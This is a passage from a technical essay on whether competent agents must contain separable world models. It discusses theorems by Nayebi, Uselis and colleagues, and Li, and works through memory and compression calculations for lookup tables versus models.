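Even knowing the exact probability that each action will succeed doesn't tell you what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi compares two worlds with two actions. In the first, a hidden coin decides the outcome whatever the agent does. In the second, the coin decides which of the two actions will succeed. Each action has a 50% chance of success in both worlds. But if one action has just succeeded, the other would also have succeeded in the first world and would have failed in the second. An investigator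 who wants to know whether a failed migration would have worked at a different hour therefore needs more than the structured world model defined here.

Nayebi's theorem also covers any kind of memory, including a context window that holds the full transcript. Such a window automatically keeps all histories separate. The agent must still respond to the differences that matter, but the theorem does not show how it does so.

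### Limits on memory and computation

Whether an agent could rely on a lookup table instead of a world model depends on the table's size. Take the randomly generated environment of Richens and colleagues, with 20 states and 5 actions. A ten-step history has a starting state followed by ten actions and ten resulting states, so there are

$$20 \times (5 \times 20)^{10} = 2 \times 10^{21}$$

possible histories. An entry that specifies one of five actions takes about 2.3 bits, so a table for a single goal would fill nearly 600 million terabytes.

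The difficulty is smaller than this figure suggests. Each action in that environment has at most five possible outcomes, and an agent that follows its table doesn't need entries for histories in which it acted differently. That leaves about 200 million ten-step histories ($20 \times 5^{10}$). Even with entries for all shorter histories, the table would take up less than 100 megabytes.

The table becomes impractical again when the agent has many goals. Suppose the agent may have to visit any ten states in a given order, as quickly as possible. There are $20^{10}$ such goals, about ten trillion, and their tables would together fill more than 700 million terabytes.

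A limit on memory would rule out this table, but it would not force the agent to have a world model. The agent only needs a list of 400 actions, one for each combination of a state and one of the 20 possible destinations. This list takes less than 1,000 bits, while a table of the environment's transition probabilities takes more than 8,000 at 16 bits per probability. The smallest agent that could handle these goals would therefore store the list rather than a world model.

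With the either-or goals, by contrast, compressing a table of the agent's answers produces a list of the environment's transition probabilities. For 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and questions about 250 trials, a table of yes-or-no answers would take about 500,000 bits, which is easily small enough to store. But a consistent agent switches answers only once for each combination, so it could store just the switching points, which give the transition probabilities. At eight bits each, these would take 16,000 bits.

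So whether compression leads to a model depends on which goals the agent has to handle. Even the agent that has the list of probabilities might not use it to plan. It could use that list to answer either-or questions and the list of 400 directions to get around, without combining the two.

Flint also described an agent that uses less memory but takes more time. It starts with an arbitrary plan, then repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts the plan to suit them. Given enough time, it should reach the same plan as an agent that first worked out how probable each model was, but it never stores its overall view of the world. One reader wondered whether the agent must still do its modelling separately to find good models to sample. Flint suspected that one could mix modelling and planning further, and suggested that the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient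 agents have to separate them.

A theorem would therefore have to assume limits on both the agent's memory and its computation, because a limit on memory alone permits Flint's slow agent and a limit on computation alone permits a huge lookup table.

### A world with separable parts

The 20 states of the random environment have no parts in common, so a model of it can be little more than a list of probabilities. In a shop described by 40 yes-or-no facts, where the agent has five possible actions, a model would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ probabilities if every combination of facts behaved in its own way, and no agent could learn them. But 1,600 probabilities are enough if the facts change independently of one another and each one's next value depends only on the action and three current facts. An agent that learned to predict such a world from limited experience would almost certainly have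 to use the world's division into parts.

Some recent theorems connect this kind of regularity to what is inside a network. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Linear classifiers then use those numbers to identify concepts, such as which animal is in the picture and whether it is indoors. Ten concepts with two values each give 1,024 combinations. A training sample might consist of just 11 images: one starting image and ten that each change a single concept.

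Suppose the classifiers recognise all 1,024 combinations after training on any sample of this kind, and assign the same probabilities whichever sample they learned from. Uselis and colleagues prove that the encoder must then represent an image with concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ as a sum with one term per concept,

$$z = u_1(c_1) + u_2(c_2) + \dots + u_k(c_k),$$

and that changes in different concepts must move $z$ in perpendicular directions. Roughly, if the direction for "dog, not cat" overlapped with the one for "indoors, not outdoors", the animal classifier's confidence would depend on the background and on which images it had learned from. Several widely used image encoders partly have this structure, and those that have more of it tend to do better on unfamiliar combinations.

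The proof assumes that the world is a combination of concepts and that the classifiers are linear. Without the second assumption, a powerful enough classifier could memorise every combination, which would make almost any encoder look well organised. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts doesn't capture how objects relate to one another, such as whether a person is sitting on a cat or a cat on a person. A world model has to represent such relations, as well as the effects of actions, which the theorem does not cover.

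Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, considers networks built from components that feed into one another. In a small example, a network must decide whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. It is trained on all eight possible inputs except 100 and 110. Its first component combines the first two digits, and its second combines the result with the third digit.

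If the first component outputs only whether its two digits differ, the network can handle the unseen inputs. For 100, the second component receives "different" and 0, the same pair it received for 010 in training. If the first component instead had a separate output for each pair of digits, the second would never have received the output for 10 together with a final 0. The network generalises because its first component discards the distinction between 10 and 01. Li proves that a network will generalise in this way if its components match the task's structure and keep exactly the distinctions that the task requires.

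### What training favours

Training may not find a compact solution even if one exists. The transformer that learned planetary orbits had 109 million parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, it would have had room for more than 200 copies of the 500,000-bit table, so a network of that size would not need to replace the table with a list of probabilities to save space.

The theorem would therefore need an assumption about training. Ruffini assumed that each extra bit in a program halves its probability. If training favoured short programs this strongly, a network with the full table would be vastly less likely than one with the 16,000-bit list. But ordinary training probably favours them less strongly. The networks trained on Manhattan's shortest routes gave good directions without learning a coherent map.

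Short solutions are not always modular either. Suppose an agent needs $m$ bits of information about the world for each of $N$ goals, and $g$ further bits to apply that information to each goal. Separate shortcuts would take $N(m+g)$ bits. A shared model would take $m + Ng$ bits, plus those needed for the planner, so it saves much space when there are many goals. This is a good reason to expect that an agent under pressure to be compact will reuse information. But the reused information may not form a separate module that we can read. A compressed computer file also stores repeated patterns only once, and it is much harder to read than the original.

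Li comes closest to connecting a training preference with structure. A component has minimum entropy if changing it alone cannot reduce the entropy of its outputs without worsening the network's fit to its training data. Li proves that such a component makes no unnecessary distinctions. However, the proof assumes that the network's components already match the task's structure, which the engineer has to ensure. It also assumes that the components' outputs preserve the necessary distinctions, which requires varied training data.

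Flint gives an example in which a need for speed leads to a separate model. A computer sends out simple robots every day to collect some resource, and bases the next day's robots on the most successful ones. It is hard to say where this process has a world model. To speed it up, engineers could use video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any new robot would perform, then search for robots predicted to perform well. The predictor would clearly be a world model. But the engineers chose this design, and Flint suspects the same information could be organised in other ways.

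Alex Altair, who has worked with Harwood and Faustino, has suggested what a theorem about training might look like. It would guarantee that an agent scores at least $1 - \epsilon$ on a measure of structure that runs from 0 to 1, where $\epsilon$ depends on the network's size, the length of its training and its performance. The theorem would first have to exclude lookup tables, because a complete table would perform best and have the least structure.

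### Structure that the premises do not contain

A theorem is uninformative if its premises already include the structure in its conclusion. One direction of Li's result has this problem. Li gives a substantial proof that the right structure leads to generalisation, but inferring structure from competence requires the converse. To prove the converse, Li assumes that a network which provably generalises has already encountered, in training, every input its components will later receive. The network's own structure then counts as a correct structure for the task, so the network trivially matches it. The proof is valid, but it does not show that the network has discovered how the task divides into parts.

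Nayebi's "informational modularity" result is about the information in an agent's memory, though it can sound like a result about the memory's structure. If an agent does well on separate groups of tests, such as one about payments and another about deliveries, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter to each group. But the memory could be a single number from 0 to 3, with one value for each combination of working or failed payments and normal or delayed deliveries, and no separate part for payments.

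Nayebi also proves that the memories of two nearly perfect agents must match, apart from relabelling, if neither agent makes distinctions that the tests do not require. Without this minimality assumption, one agent could store the whole transcript and the other a short summary. The theorem for agents that make errors does not need the assumption.

These cases support the pessimistic view that any premises strong enough to guarantee structure will nearly assume it. Flint's agent also supports this view, because an agent with a separate model and one without can end up with the same plan, so success alone cannot show that an agent has a separate model. If we also assume that training prefers modular solutions and that one is available, we have already assumed most of the conclusion.

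But the premises can restrict an agent's internal workings without describing their structure. In the either-or example, we required correct answers to 500,000 questions and limited the agent's memory to, say, 20,000 bits. Neither requirement involves probabilities, but together they rule out a plain table of answers and make the list of probabilities the natural solution. Uselis and colleagues assume that simple classifiers can read each concept, which resembles the first condition in the definition of a structured world model, but they derive the sum and the perpendicular directions from their premises.

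The first four conditions also seem plausible for capable agents. Companies train agents on many kinds of task, no agent can store a response to every situation, and much of the world consists of parts that recur in new combinations. It is therefore reasonable to expect an agent to represent many of the world's variables and dynamics compactly. It is much less certain that these representations will be separate from the agent's goals or that the agent will use them to choose actions. The language models that went back and forth on a grid often represented which move was better but chose a worse one.

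We may be able to prove a modest theorem about reuse. Suppose we could show that each of 100 families of goals requires the same 16,000 bits of information about the world. Separate copies would take 1.6 million bits, so an agent with only 200,000 bits of memory could not keep one for each family. It would have to use some of the same stored information for different goals. This argument doesn't assume that training favours modularity, but it wouldn't show that the shared information forms a distinct part of the agent.
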